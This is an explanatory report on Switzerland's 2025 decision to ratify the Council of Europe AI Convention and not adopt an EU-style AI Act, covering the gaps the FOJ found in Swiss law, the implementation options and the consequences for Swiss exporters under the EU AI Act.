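# Switzerland's February 2025 decision on AI regulation

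## What did the Federal Council decide, and how did it reach the decision?

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member national government, decided that the country will ratify the Council of Europe's treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) and amend Swiss law where needed to comply. It also decided against a general AI law like the European Union's. Switzerland had no general AI law at the time and still has none.

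The fullest official account in English is *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page published the same day by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), which led the preparatory work. Under the decision, the treaty becomes part of Swiss law. Where this requires new legislation, the changes should be as sector-specific as possible. Rules that apply across sectors are to be limited to areas central to fundamental rights, and the page's only example is data protection. Non-binding measures, such as voluntary declarations by companies or solutions developed by an industry itself, will supplement the legislation. In its press release that day, *AI regulation* (2025), the Federal Council also announced that work on rules for individual sectors, including healthcare and transport, would continue.

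The approach aims to strengthen Switzerland as a location for innovation, safeguard fundamental rights (the government counts economic freedom among them), and increase public trust in AI.

The Federal Council also told the Federal Department of Justice and Police (FDJP) to prepare a draft for consultation by the end of 2026, with legal measures particularly on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision. It told the department for environment, transport, energy and communications (DETEC) to plan non-binding measures by the same date, taking into account how well the Swiss approach fits those of the main trading partners. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, the FDJP's Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) is writing the bill, and DETEC's OFCOM is responsible for the non-binding measures. The consultation has since been delayed to spring 2027, according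 to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), updated on 28 October 2026, which also adds risk assessment to the list of subjects. The government has published no bill text, so the content of the law beyond these subjects remains open.

### The treaty, the EU law and the road to ratification

The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, usually shortened to "AI Convention". The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 after negotiations among 57 countries, which Switzerland chaired. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout the life of an AI system. They must also provide legal remedies and a way to assess risks. They have wide latitude in how they meet these obligations, and the treaty itself does not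 ban any AI application.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is mainly a law on product safety. It sorts AI systems by level of risk. It prohibits a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, requires high-risk systems to meet strict conditions before they reach the market, and places much lighter requirements on the rest. The Act does not bind Switzerland, but it can apply to Swiss companies active in the EU market.

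Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, the head of DETEC, signed the AI Convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025 (Bern University of Applied Sciences, *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*). The signature alone does not bind Switzerland to the treaty's obligations. The draft legislation must first go through consultation, where cantons, parties and associations comment on it. The Federal Council then sends Parliament a bill with an explanatory report, called a dispatch. If Parliament approves, 50,000 voters can demand a popular vote, known as an optional referendum. Parliament or the voters could therefore still stop the ratification that the government has decided to seek.

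### Preparation, 2018 to 2024

The Federal Council based its decision on a 37-page report, OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025). The report also shows how far official thinking had moved in five years. In 2018 the Federal Council had set up a cross-departmental working group on AI. The group reported in 2019 that Switzerland was well positioned and that the general legal framework was in principle sufficient for the challenges of the time, but that certain areas of application needed considerable clarification and action. From then on, each specialist office dealt with AI in the laws of its own field. The Federal Council added seven guidelines for the federal administration in 2020 and a competence network for the administration's AI projects in 2022, neither of which created duties for private companies.

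By 2023 this position was under pressure. Generative AI had reached the general public, and both the AI Convention and the EU AI Act were close to completion. Within Switzerland, Marcel Dobler called for clarity in a parliamentary request, as did a later appeal from a coalition around the organisation AlgorithmWatch, which warned of discrimination by AI. The government's legislative plan called for a fundamental decision on regulation in the first half of the 2023–2027 period.

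On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council asked DETEC to provide an overview of possible approaches by the end of 2024. The Federal Council (2023) wanted the analysis to build on existing Swiss law, identify approaches compatible with both the AI Convention and the EU AI Act, and pay particular attention to fundamental rights. The outcome was not to be decided in advance. Around 25 federal agencies took part, led by OFCOM and the Europe Division of the foreign ministry. Companies, academics and civil society groups could present their positions at meetings of the Plateforme Tripartite, a forum open to anyone interested. In September 2024 officials also met representatives of the cantonal governments.

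The overview drew on three background studies. The longest, at 184 pages, is the FOJ (Bundesamt für Justiz) study *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). It compares Swiss law with the AI Convention, examines the EU AI Act, and covers fields that cut across sectors, such as copyright, liability, labour and criminal law. According to OFCOM's summary, existing law largely answers the questions that AI raises in those fields, but ratifying the convention would require new rules on transparency, on assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems, and on oversight. Officials thus still considered the general framework sound, as they had in 2019, but no longer considered it sufficient.

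A comparison of 20 countries on six continents gave the government less guidance. All 20 recognised a need for action, but OFCOM found no approach that clearly prevailed. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred rules by sector, while Brazil, Canada and South Korea were working on horizontal laws, which apply one set of principles to all fields. Outside the EU, very few of the countries had binding rules specific to AI in autumn 2024.

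OFCOM had little economic evidence. It had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered its questionnaire about the effects of the EU AI Act, probably because they had no experience with the Act yet. Industry had no common position, although many of the business representatives consulted were critical of adopting the Act in full.

### What the federal agencies answered

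The remaining study, published in German, covered AI regulation in individual sectors: *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024) by BAKOM, the German abbreviation for OFCOM. It centres on a survey from spring 2024, when OFCOM sent an online form to 66 federal agencies asking about current and planned regulation of AI in their fields. OFCOM let the agencies define AI themselves and received 41 responses.

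According to the German study, 80% of those who answered said that sector rules alone were not enough and that a cross-sector approach seemed sensible. The overview reports the same figure in weaker terms, saying that an overarching approach did "not seem out of place" to them. The agencies argued that rules made sector by sector would not arrive everywhere in time and could diverge, which would weaken legal certainty. Several answers also mentioned compatibility with EU law and the expertise and staff that a common approach would save.

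If the 80% refers to all 41 responses, it represents about 33 agencies, or half of those OFCOM approached. It also counts every office equally, whether AI is central or marginal to its field. The result still carries some weight because these offices draft and apply sector rules, and one might have expected them to defend their own authority. The agencies wanted common answers to common problems such as transparency, but they wanted to keep solving sector-specific questions within each sector, so their answers do not amount to support for a Swiss version of the EU AI Act.

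### Three options and their ratings

OFCOM arranged the possible approaches so that each includes the one before it and goes further.

The most modest option was to continue with sector rules only. Specialist offices would keep amending their own laws where they saw a need, as the energy and finance authorities were already considering. Cross-sector laws such as the Data Protection Act would still apply to AI, and specific provisions could change. But Switzerland would not ratify the AI Convention, and nobody at federal level would coordinate the response to problems shared by all sectors.

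Under the middle option, Switzerland would ratify the AI Convention and continue sector work alongside some federal coordination. OFCOM outlined two versions of this option. With minimum implementation, the state would have heavier duties than companies. For example, the duty to assess an AI system's risks could apply to public bodies and a limited group of private ones, and existing authorities would supervise with the power to investigate but not to impose sanctions. With more extensive implementation, companies and public bodies would have similarly extensive duties, and supervisors could be allowed to issue decisions and penalties. OFCOM presented these measures as possibilities to examine later.

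The most ambitious option was to ratify the AI Convention and also regulate AI systems as products, with the same risk levels as the EU AI Act, probably in a separate law. Switzerland would then have nearly as much AI regulation as an EU member state. Swiss exporters would gain easier access to the EU market only if Switzerland and the EU also extended their agreement on recognising each other's product checks.

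OFCOM rated the options in words rather than scores, and it did not rate every option against every aim. The table combines its closing assessment with the remarks in its description of each option.

| Option | Innovation | Fundamental rights | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector rules only | Few rules and plenty of leeway for business | Protection could be patchy or late | Gaps on transparency could damage trust |
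| Ratify, minimum implementation | More flexible rules for companies than for the state | Protection of the bare essentials | Stronger if coordination and oversight work efficiently |
| Ratify, more extensive implementation | Possibly more requirements for business | More comprehensive protection | Stronger if coordination and oversight work efficiently |
| Ratify and align with the EU AI Act | Some restraint on the economy and new import barriers, but easier EU access if the recognition agreement grows too | No separate verdict | The rules would have to stay clear and transparent |

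OFCOM did not recommend an option, but it concluded that the three aims would be difficult to meet with sector rules alone. That approach did best on freedom for business and worst on the other two counts. A government that put innovation first might still have chosen it, but the Federal Council told Parliament in May 2025 that it considers the three aims equally important. The legal website datenrecht.ch reproduces this answer as *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*.

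The ratings are officials' expectations about laws that nobody had drafted. OFCOM assumed that continuing with sector rules would cost least, but considered it impossible at that stage to seriously estimate the cost of any option.

### Why "sector by sector" is only partly right

Short accounts of the decision, including the BFH article's introduction, often call it sector-specific. Switzerland's main business federation, economiesuisse, welcomed it in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* as a continuation of the sectoral approach. The term fairly describes how the government wants to draft its amendments.

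The Federal Council chose to regulate AI by sector where possible, so calling its decision "sectoral" is misleading. It had the option of a purely sectoral approach but decided instead to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which entails general rules as well. OFCOM had concluded that measures across sectors appear necessary even with minimum implementation. Transparency and non-discrimination concern more than one sector, and in October 2026 Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* listed both, along with data protection, among the areas for general regulation. How much can be regulated by sector will not be clear until the FOJ presents its draft.

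The Federal Council also turned down alignment with the EU AI Act. The law firm Homburger wrote in *Swiss AI Regulation* that there will be no "Swiss AI Act". More precisely, the government said in its answer of May 2025 that it opposes a horizontal law devoted solely to the product safety of AI systems. It has not ruled out product rules in individual sectors or even bans on particular practices, but thought it too early to name any. The decision also does not settle whether the general rules will go into existing statutes or a new one, which OFCOM had treated as a technical question for later.

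That leaves the middle option, and the government has not publicly said whether it wants the weaker or the stronger version. In the interpellation (a parliamentary question) that the government answered in May 2025, Marti asked whether the Federal Council would settle for a minimal implementation or seek a more far-reaching one that includes private actors. According to the text on datenrecht.ch, the government used neither label and replied that the rules would mainly affect state actors, and private ones where necessary, in cases where fundamental rights may be at stake.

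The emphasis on the state suggests minimum implementation but does not prove it. Even the minimum version, as OFCOM described it, places some duties on companies, and "where necessary" could cover few companies or many. Homburger likewise noted after the decision that the government had not yet decided on specific changes to the law. OFCOM's October 2026 update names the subjects of the draft act but does not specify which private companies will have to comply.

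## What would ratifying the AI Convention change in Swiss law, and when?

Ratifying the AI Convention would bind Switzerland as a state but give individuals few rights they could immediately use in court. The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) concluded that the treaty is not directly applicable. It sets obligations for governments, and people and companies acquire rights and duties only once national law implements them. The FOJ did not rule out that a court might find a single provision directly applicable, or might call on Parliament to act if Switzerland neglected an obligation. The practical effect of ratification therefore depends mainly on which Swiss laws change.

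The FOJ analysed the treaty article by article, based on federal law as it stood on 31 August 2024. It worked to a short deadline and left many questions for closer study. The Federal Council has not said which of the measures in the analysis it will adopt.

### Where existing law is enough

Article 5 obliges states to keep AI from undermining democratic institutions, the separation of powers and the independence of the courts. They must also protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form their opinions freely. The FOJ saw no need for further legislation here. The Constitution already protects voters' free formation of opinion, and the courts can annul a vote after very serious deception. It is enough that an effect on the result appears possible, which could matter when AI-generated falsehoods spread online, because their influence is hard to measure. Criminal provisions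 on incitement to hatred, defamation and the misuse of someone's identity apply whatever tool the offender uses.

This protection has limits. The rules on political rights take effect only after a violation, and the ban on political advertising covers radio and television but not social media. The FOJ also counted on a separate law on large online platforms, then in preparation, to strengthen users' rights and transparency.

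Under Article 19, governments should bring important questions about AI into public discussion and consult the groups concerned. Switzerland already routinely consults on draft laws, so it needs no new procedure to comply.

On human dignity (Article 7), the FOJ found that the Constitution already prohibits some extreme uses of AI by the state, such as permanent surveillance to score people's social behaviour. Liability rules (Article 9) also apply whether or not an AI system caused the harm, although the FOJ expected better transparency to make them more effective.

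### Where existing law falls short

Swiss law falls short most clearly on Article 8, which requires transparency and oversight suited to an AI system's context and risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Anyone can already request documents from federal authorities under the freedom of information act, and the Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP) requires those who collect personal data to inform the people concerned. The FOJ considered these rules insufficient, at least for the public sector.

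Part of the difficulty is technical, because even the developers of a machine-learning system may be unable to explain why it produced a particular result. The system derives its own rules from correlations in large amounts of data, whereas people who write a program's rules themselves can usually explain a result by retracing the program's steps. The FOJ suggested detailed documentation, regular audits and tests. It also listed a compulsory public register of AI systems used by public bodies. The federal administration's competence network for AI already keeps a register, but reporting to it is voluntary. Another possibility was a duty to label AI-generated content, which Swiss law does not generally require. Any such rule would have to respect trade secrets, other people's data and the needs of law enforcement.

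Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies when an AI system violates people's rights. States must make existing kinds of legal action usable against systems that outsiders struggle to understand, but they need not create new ones. Under Article 15, states must also provide procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights, and should ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. In Switzerland, parties to official proceedings can already inspect their files, and authorities must give reasons for their decisions, but the FOJ still found a need for action under both articles.

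Article 13 less clearly requires a change in Swiss law. It calls on states to allow controlled environments in which developers can test AI systems under official supervision. Swiss law permits pilot projects in several fields, and the authorities have approved more than ten in automated driving alone. The FOJ found few or no "regulatory sandboxes" in the narrow sense, where companies try out products on the market with temporary relief from certain rules. It said a sandbox launched by the canton of Zurich in 2022 could serve as a model, but left open whether Switzerland needs more of them.

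It is less clear what Article 10, which covers discrimination, would change. The Constitution forbids the state to discriminate, but Swiss law protects people from discrimination by private parties only on certain grounds or in certain fields, such as sex discrimination at work. Legal scholars criticised these gaps long before AI became an issue, and in 2016 the Federal Council declined to introduce a general ban in private law. The FOJ expected AI to worsen and accelerate the existing problems and to affect whole groups at once. It still considered a general ban a political decision, because it thought protection should not depend on whether a person or a machine discriminates. But it considered legislation necessary to make discrimination by AI easier to detect.

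### The largest gaps: risk assessment and oversight

Article 16 requires states to provide a framework for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessment must continue throughout a system's life, with monitoring and documentation, and the effort should match the severity and likelihood of the harm. States must also consider whether particular uses call for a ban or moratorium.

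Swiss law has no such framework for AI. The nearest equivalent is Article 22 FADP, which requires anyone planning to process personal data to first carry out an impact assessment if the processing could pose a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. That duty does not cover systems that use no personal data, and it is not designed to identify harm to elections or the courts. Private companies are also exempt in some cases. The FOJ wanted Parliament to coordinate any new assessment duty with the existing one. It also thought a legal definition of AI systems desirable, to make clear when the new duty applies. Swiss law has none today because legislators have generally written technology-neutral rules.

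Article 26 requires each state to set up or designate at least one independent mechanism to oversee compliance with the treaty, with adequate powers, expertise and resources. The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC) can investigate and prohibit data processing that violates the FADP, and other authorities supervise their own sectors, but none has a mandate covering the whole treaty. According to Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*, Switzerland will examine both state supervision and co-regulation, in which an industry sets rules for itself under government oversight. The government has not announced which body or bodies would be responsible.

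### How far would the rules reach private companies?

The states negotiating the treaty disagreed about whether it should cover the private sector, and settled on a compromise. States that ratify it must apply its provisions to public authorities and to private parties acting on their behalf. They must also address the risks from other private activity in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the same provisions or by taking other measures. Each state must declare its choice when it ratifies, and can change it later.

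The treaty's explanatory report allows those other measures to be administrative or even voluntary. The FOJ doubted that this would work in Switzerland. Imposing AI duties on companies can restrict their economic freedom, a fundamental right, and the Constitution generally requires an act of Parliament for that, so an official directive would not be enough. Purely voluntary commitments avoid this problem, but the FOJ doubted that they could achieve the treaty's aims without some action by the state, such as obliging companies to create their own rules or supporting them in doing so. The FOJ therefore rejected self-regulation as the only instrument but left it a substantial role. The Swiss government likewise describes self-regulation, which it has discussed with the media and energy industries, as a contribution to implementing the treaty.

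The FOJ assumed that Switzerland would also apply the treaty's provisions to the private sector, but only where fundamental rights have effect between private parties, known as horizontal effect. In Switzerland this effect is usually indirect. The Constitution binds the state, and legislators and courts apply its values to private relationships through ordinary law, including the FADP, the Gender Equality Act and the Civil Code's protection of personality. Equal pay for women and men is the only right that the Constitution itself applies directly between private parties. Ratification would not extend horizontal effect any further, but later court decisions or other human rights treaties could, and the AI rules would then apply more widely too.

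The treaty also leaves out some activities altogether:

- **National defence** is outside its scope, because the Council of Europe has no authority in this field.
- **National security** is optional. States may apply the treaty to it but do not have to. Routine police work does not count as national security unless national security is actually at stake.
- **Research and development** is exempt as long as developers have not released the system for use and their tests do not endanger human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

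Switzerland argued during the negotiations that the treaty should cover national security in full. The FOJ based its analysis on that position and therefore treated the intelligence service as covered. It is not known whether the draft law will follow that position. Fundamental rights continue to apply in all three fields, whatever the treaty exempts.

### What minimum and more extensive implementation could mean

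OFCOM's two levels of implementation differ mainly in how far companies would share the state's duties. In the table, the entries on impact assessments and supervisors follow OFCOM's examples. The entries on registers and discrimination are inferred by applying the same distinction to the measures the FOJ lists.

| | Law today | Minimum implementation | More extensive implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
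| Public registers of AI systems | Voluntary reporting by public bodies | Could become compulsory for public bodies | Could also include some private systems |
| Impact assessments | Only for high-risk processing of personal data | Public bodies and a limited group of private ones | Similar duties for public bodies and companies |
| Discrimination by private parties | Protection by ground or field | Existing protection, with checks where an assessment is compulsory | Such checks at many more companies; a general ban would need a separate political decision |
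| Supervisors' powers | The FDPIC can prohibit unlawful data processing | Existing authorities investigate but do not impose sanctions | Authorities could issue binding decisions and penalties |

Under the minimum version in the last row, supervisors might only be able to investigate, which would give them less power over AI risks in general than the FDPIC already has over personal data. An authority that discovered a discriminatory system might then have to rely on publicity or on lawsuits by the people affected, unless the system also broke data protection law.

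### A job applicant and a lawnmower

Suppose a private employer uses AI to rank job applicants. A human resources manager looks at the ranking, confirms it and invites the people at the top. An applicant near the bottom receives a rejection.

Article 21 FADP gives her little help today. It requires the employer to inform her about a decision based exclusively on automated processing if the decision has legal consequences for her or affects her considerably. She could then state her point of view and ask for a human to review the decision. But the FOJ reads the article as covering only fully automated decisions, not those in which AI assists a human, however influential the assistance. Article 21 therefore does not apply to her case, because the manager confirmed the decision.

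This reading could change without new legislation. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Swiss courts do not have to follow that ruling, and the FOJ recommended only watching its effects. If Swiss courts adopted the same reasoning, a ranking that largely determines who gets an interview might fall under Article 21 after all.

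Existing law also requires the employer to inform applicants that it is collecting their data. The employer may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment too, since such an assessment should consider harms like being refused a job. The Gender Equality Act forbids it to disadvantage women or men, directly or indirectly, when hiring. These rules help only if someone notices the problem. The FOJ cited Amazon's experimental recruiting software, which systematically marked down women's CVs because it had learned from ten years of unequal hiring. Removing the applicants' sex from the data did not solve the problem, because the program could infer it from other information. An applicant who sees only her own rejection can hardly detect such a pattern.

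If Parliament extended the duty to partly automated decisions, the employer would have to tell her that AI had contributed to the result. If it also extended her right of access, she could ask about the logic behind the ranking. The FOJ raised both possibilities for public bodies and private companies. This information would not prove discrimination, but she would at least know that an AI system was involved and that she could ask questions about it.

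The employer's duties and the supervisor's powers would depend on the level of implementation. With minimum implementation, only a limited group of private companies would have to assess their AI systems. If the employer were not among them, nobody would have to test the ranking for bias before using it, apart from any check under the FADP. A supervisor could investigate a complaint but not impose a penalty. With more extensive implementation, the employer could have to assess the system much as a public authority would, and a supervisor could order it to correct the ranking or stop using it. The draft law may combine elements of both.

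The FOJ's example of a product outside the treaty is a robotic lawnmower that cuts only half the garden. The owner has lost money and may have a warranty claim against the seller, but the defect does not affect a fundamental right. The same goes for a smart fridge that sets the wrong temperature. Both products may contain more sophisticated AI than the employer's ranking tool, but whether the treaty applies depends on the right at stake, not on the technology. The FOJ cautioned that the line is not always clear. If the mower had a camera and recorded the neighbours, for example, privacy would be at stake and data protection law would apply.

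### A new act or amendments, and the role of the cantons

The government has not made clear whether it wants a new AI act or amendments to existing laws. OFCOM refers to a "draft act" in its October 2026 update, and the Federal Chancellery to a "bill", but either term could describe a package of amendments. The FOJ deliberately left the question open in 2024, noting that new duties for companies could go into private law, public law or a mixed statute like the FADP. Under the Constitution, the most important rules, including those that restrict fundamental rights, must be in an act passed by Parliament, so the government could settle only the details by ordinance.

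A federal law would also not be enough to implement the treaty fully. The cantons must implement it wherever they have the power to legislate, including in most of education, as well as for data processing by cantonal and communal authorities. If a cantonal school used AI to rank applicants for a teaching post, cantonal data protection law would generally apply instead of the FADP. The FOJ did not examine cantonal or communal law, so its analysis does not show how large the gaps are there.

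### The timetable

Switzerland signed the convention in March 2025, and the consultation is now due in spring 2027, about two years later. OFCOM announced the new date in October 2026 without giving a reason for the delay, and Swiss IT Magazine's report the same day gave none either. The Federal Chancellery's undated web page still lists the original deadline, the end of 2026. OFCOM's announcement contains no dates for the later steps, from the government's bill to Parliament through to ratification.

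The draft's announced subjects now include risk assessment, which brings them closer to the FOJ's findings, since Article 16 accounts for one of the two largest gaps. This may not be a change of policy, because the original mandate introduced its four subjects with "particularly", which left room for others. The draft now seems more likely to include some form of assessment duty, though that duty could still apply mainly to the state.

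The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In October, OFCOM did not say whether this had happened or which states had ratified it.

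## How does the Swiss approach differ from the EU AI Act, and what does that mean for exporters?

The AI Convention protects people's rights, while the EU AI Act mainly regulates products. The Federal Council chose the convention but not the Act, which kept the EU's product rules out of Swiss law. Swiss exporters still have to follow those rules in the EU, and some may have to pay for extra checks there.

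### A rights treaty and a product law

OFCOM describes the Act's protection of fundamental rights as indirect, with few rights that individuals can invoke themselves. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, who develop high-risk AI systems and bring them to market, but deployers, who use the systems in their work, also have duties. The treaty instead places its duties on states. Complying with the Act does not guarantee compliance with the treaty. The law firm VISCHER, in *Switzerland* (2025), thought that even EU member states might have to amend their laws to meet it.

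In the table, an asterisk marks every Swiss entry that depends on the unpublished draft law.

| | Switzerland | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | The state, and private companies where fundamental rights are at stake* | Providers and deployers, public and private alike |
| Risk levels | No fixed classes planned; measures depend on how severe and likely the harm is* | Four levels: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable |
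| Bans | Existing law bars some uses by the state; new bans are possible* | A list of banned practices, such as social scoring |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules announced* | Separate duties since August 2025 |
| Supervision | Existing authorities, at least under minimum implementation* | National authorities, and the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models and some systems built on them |
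| Penalties | None under minimum implementation, possible under the more extensive version* | Fines, plus daily payments that the AI Office can impose on those who obstruct it |

VISCHER expected the Swiss authorities to gain powers to investigate AI but no new powers to impose sanctions. That matches OFCOM's minimum version, which the government has not said it will choose. The firm also expected any debate about new bans to concern individual fields. The only example it found in the Federal Office of Justice's analysis was emotion recognition in the workplace, which the EU prohibits.

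Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Providers of systems intended for other purposes must take reasonable measures to prevent them from producing such material.

The two approaches also differ on general-purpose models, which can handle many different tasks and underlie applications such as ChatGPT. A Swiss developer that offers such a model in the EU must meet the Act's duties for these models. If it offers the model only in Switzerland, it has no comparable AI duties, although data protection and other general laws still apply.

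### When the Act binds a Swiss company

The EU AI Act can apply to companies wherever they are based. According to OFCOM, it covers Swiss companies that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there, and those that EU clients hire for services involving high-risk AI. It also applies if a system runs in Switzerland but someone uses its output in the EU. Without this rule, companies could avoid the Act by running their systems abroad and sending only the results to the EU.

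An employer in Bern that uses an AI tool to rank applicants for a job there is outside the EU AI Act. If a recruitment agency runs the same tool in Zurich and sends the ranking to a client in Munich, the Act applies because the output is used in the EU. Software for employment decisions generally counts as high-risk, so the agency and the tool's provider would face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban.

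The Act may still affect the tool used in Bern. VISCHER thought Swiss companies were unlikely to buy products that were not also made for the EU market, and most of the Act's requirements fall on the provider. A Swiss applicant could therefore benefit from testing and documentation done for EU customers. But she could not invoke the Act against the Bern employer, and no EU authority would supervise how that employer used the ranking.

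The strict duties start later than the Swiss government's 2025 report assumed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

- **High-risk uses**, such as employment decisions: 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- **High-risk AI in regulated products**, such as lifts: 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

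Some other duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists the disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes among them. A Swiss company with a customer chatbot in the EU may therefore have duties now even if nothing it sells is high-risk.

### Why Swiss product checks do not cover the EU's AI rules

Manufacturers of many industrial products must show that a product meets the legal requirements before they sell it, a process called conformity assessment. For less risky products, manufacturers can often declare conformity themselves, while other products need a check by an independent body.

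Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's conformity assessments under a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), so a manufacturer needs only one assessment to sell in both markets. According to OFCOM, the agreement covers around two thirds of Swiss-EU trade in industrial products by value. The Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) says it covers 73% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU.

Mutual recognition depends on Switzerland and the EU having equivalent rules. For machinery, Kanton Zürich (2025) explained that the Swiss ordinance is equivalent to the EU directive, and that the MRA's machinery chapter builds on this to ease access to the EU market. When the EU changes its rules, Switzerland has to adapt its own, and both sides then have to update the chapter.

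The system has stalled at the second step. EDA says that the EU has in principle refused updates since May 2021 because of unresolved institutional questions in its relationship with Switzerland. Medical devices were the first products affected. Switzerland adopted legislation corresponding to the EU's new rules, but the EU still would not update the agreement, so Swiss manufacturers now need an assessment by a body in the EU and an authorised representative there, who takes on some of the manufacturer's obligations.

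The AI Act adds requirements that the MRA has never covered. OFCOM counted 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors as affected, including machinery, lifts, toys, medical devices and motor vehicles. The Act treats a product in those sectors as high-risk only if it belongs to a category that requires assessment by an outside body and either contains an AI safety component or is itself an AI system.

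The EU has also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists the user or improves performance does not count unless its failure would endanger people or property. For example, a system that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger would count, but one that reduces the lift's electricity use normally would not.

### A machine maker's second assessment

Suppose a Swiss company builds an industrial press with a camera and an AI system that stops the press when a hand comes too close. The AI is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. If the press needs an outside assessment, the MRA allows a Swiss body to assess it against Swiss rules, and the company can then sell it in both Switzerland and the EU.

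OFCOM expected this to change in August 2027. A body in the EU would have to assess the AI component under the AI Act, in addition to the existing assessment of the press. The company would also have to appoint an authorised representative in the EU for the AI aspects and put the importer's address on the packaging.

OFCOM had no Swiss figures for the added cost. It cited the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which put the total cost of complying with the planned Act at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Conformity assessments could cost a further 2–5%. For a €1 million investment, this would mean up to €40,000–50,000 for compliance and another €20,000–50,000 for the assessment. These estimates predate both the Act's adoption and its later revision, and they do not cover what a second assessment would cost a Swiss exporter.

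OFCOM's account is now out of date for machinery. The EU moved machinery into the group of products it regulates mainly through sector laws, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to the press. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The company will have to meet similar standards for its AI, but under one product law instead of two.

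A more immediate problem is the EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027. In its *Stellungnahme des KMU Forums vom 06.11.2025 zur Totalrevision der Maschinenverordnung* (2025), the KMU-Forum, a federal commission on small and medium-sized firms, expected the planned Swiss version to require manufacturers to pay for design changes and staff training. It also noted that six categories of machines or related products will need an outside assessment. Switzerland wants to adopt the EU rules and have the MRA chapter updated. Without that update, the press maker, like makers of medical devices, could need an EU assessment and an EU representative for the whole machine. This would also affect machine makers that don't use AI.

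A lift maker's situation is closer to what OFCOM described, though the deadline is now August 2028. The second assessment is less certain than it seemed, because the revised EU rules make clear that a high-risk AI component does not automatically require an outside body. Where the law on lifts allows a procedure based on recognised technical standards, the manufacturer can still choose it. A lift model on the EU market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new AI requirements unless its design changes significantly.

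The rules for medical devices may change again. The European Commission said in a letter to Germany's upper house, *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2026), that it was dealing with the overlap between these rules and the AI Act in a separate revision.

### Could the MRA be extended to AI?

OFCOM considered an update or extension possible only once a new package of treaties between Switzerland and the EU enters into force, in 2028 at the earliest. The package is still before Parliament. The Council of States, which represents the cantons, clearly approved it on 1 October 2026. It also voted to require a majority of the cantons as well as a majority of voters (Blunschi, 2026, *Ständerat bleibt bei Bilateralen III auf Kurs*). A committee of the National Council, the other chamber, wants the same double majority for the part that stabilises existing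 agreements such as the MRA (Meier, 2026, *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für Bilaterale III*).

In December the full National Council agreed to debate the package in detail (Hagen, 2026, *Nationalrat tritt auf Diskussion über neue bilaterale Verträge mit der EU ein*). The package still needs final approval, and a popular vote could stop it. The earliest date OFCOM has given is still 2028.

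Even if the package enters into force, the MRA will not automatically cover AI. Both sides would have to agree to extend it, and Swiss law would need obligations equivalent to the AI Act's in key respects. The Federal Council has decided against a general law of that kind.

Machinery may now be easier to include in the mutual recognition agreement (MRA). The EU will put the AI requirements for machines into its machinery law, so Switzerland could copy them into its own machinery ordinance without adopting the rest of the AI Act. This would fit the Federal Council's preference for sector rules, but the government has not announced such a step. The EU would also have to agree to update the MRA's machinery chapter.

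### Should Switzerland align its law with the Act?

Supporters of alignment can point to the size of the EU market, which OFCOM calls the main one for Swiss AI products and services. With equivalent law and an extended MRA, a Swiss body could assess a product once for both markets. Companies would need to learn only one set of requirements. A product developed only for Switzerland would already largely comply if a customer later used it in the EU.

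But the main benefit depends on the EU agreeing to extend the MRA, while the duties would apply regardless. Companies that sell only in Switzerland would have to assess risks, check data quality and keep detailed documentation for high-risk systems, without gaining any EU sales. OFCOM said it could not estimate how many such products there are. Exporters already subject to the Act would probably have no additional costs, so most of the new burden would fall on companies in the home market. Imports from non-EU countries that do not follow the Act could also face new barriers.

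These economic objections leave out the people affected by AI systems in Switzerland. Duties for a company that sells only in Switzerland could protect its customers even if they did nothing for exports. The Swiss draft may provide some of this protection through rules on transparency and risk assessment, but nobody can compare it with the protection under the EU AI Act until the draft is public.

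Many of the businesses OFCOM consulted wanted Switzerland to wait and see how EU countries applied the Act. The later changes support that advice, since Switzerland would already have had to revise the deadlines, the treatment of machinery and the definition of a safety component if it had copied the original text in 2025. Businesses also asked the government to avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss rules that contradict the EU's or go further. Even without copying the Act, the draft could create this problem, for example if it required a risk assessment that exporters could not combine with the one they prepare for the EU.

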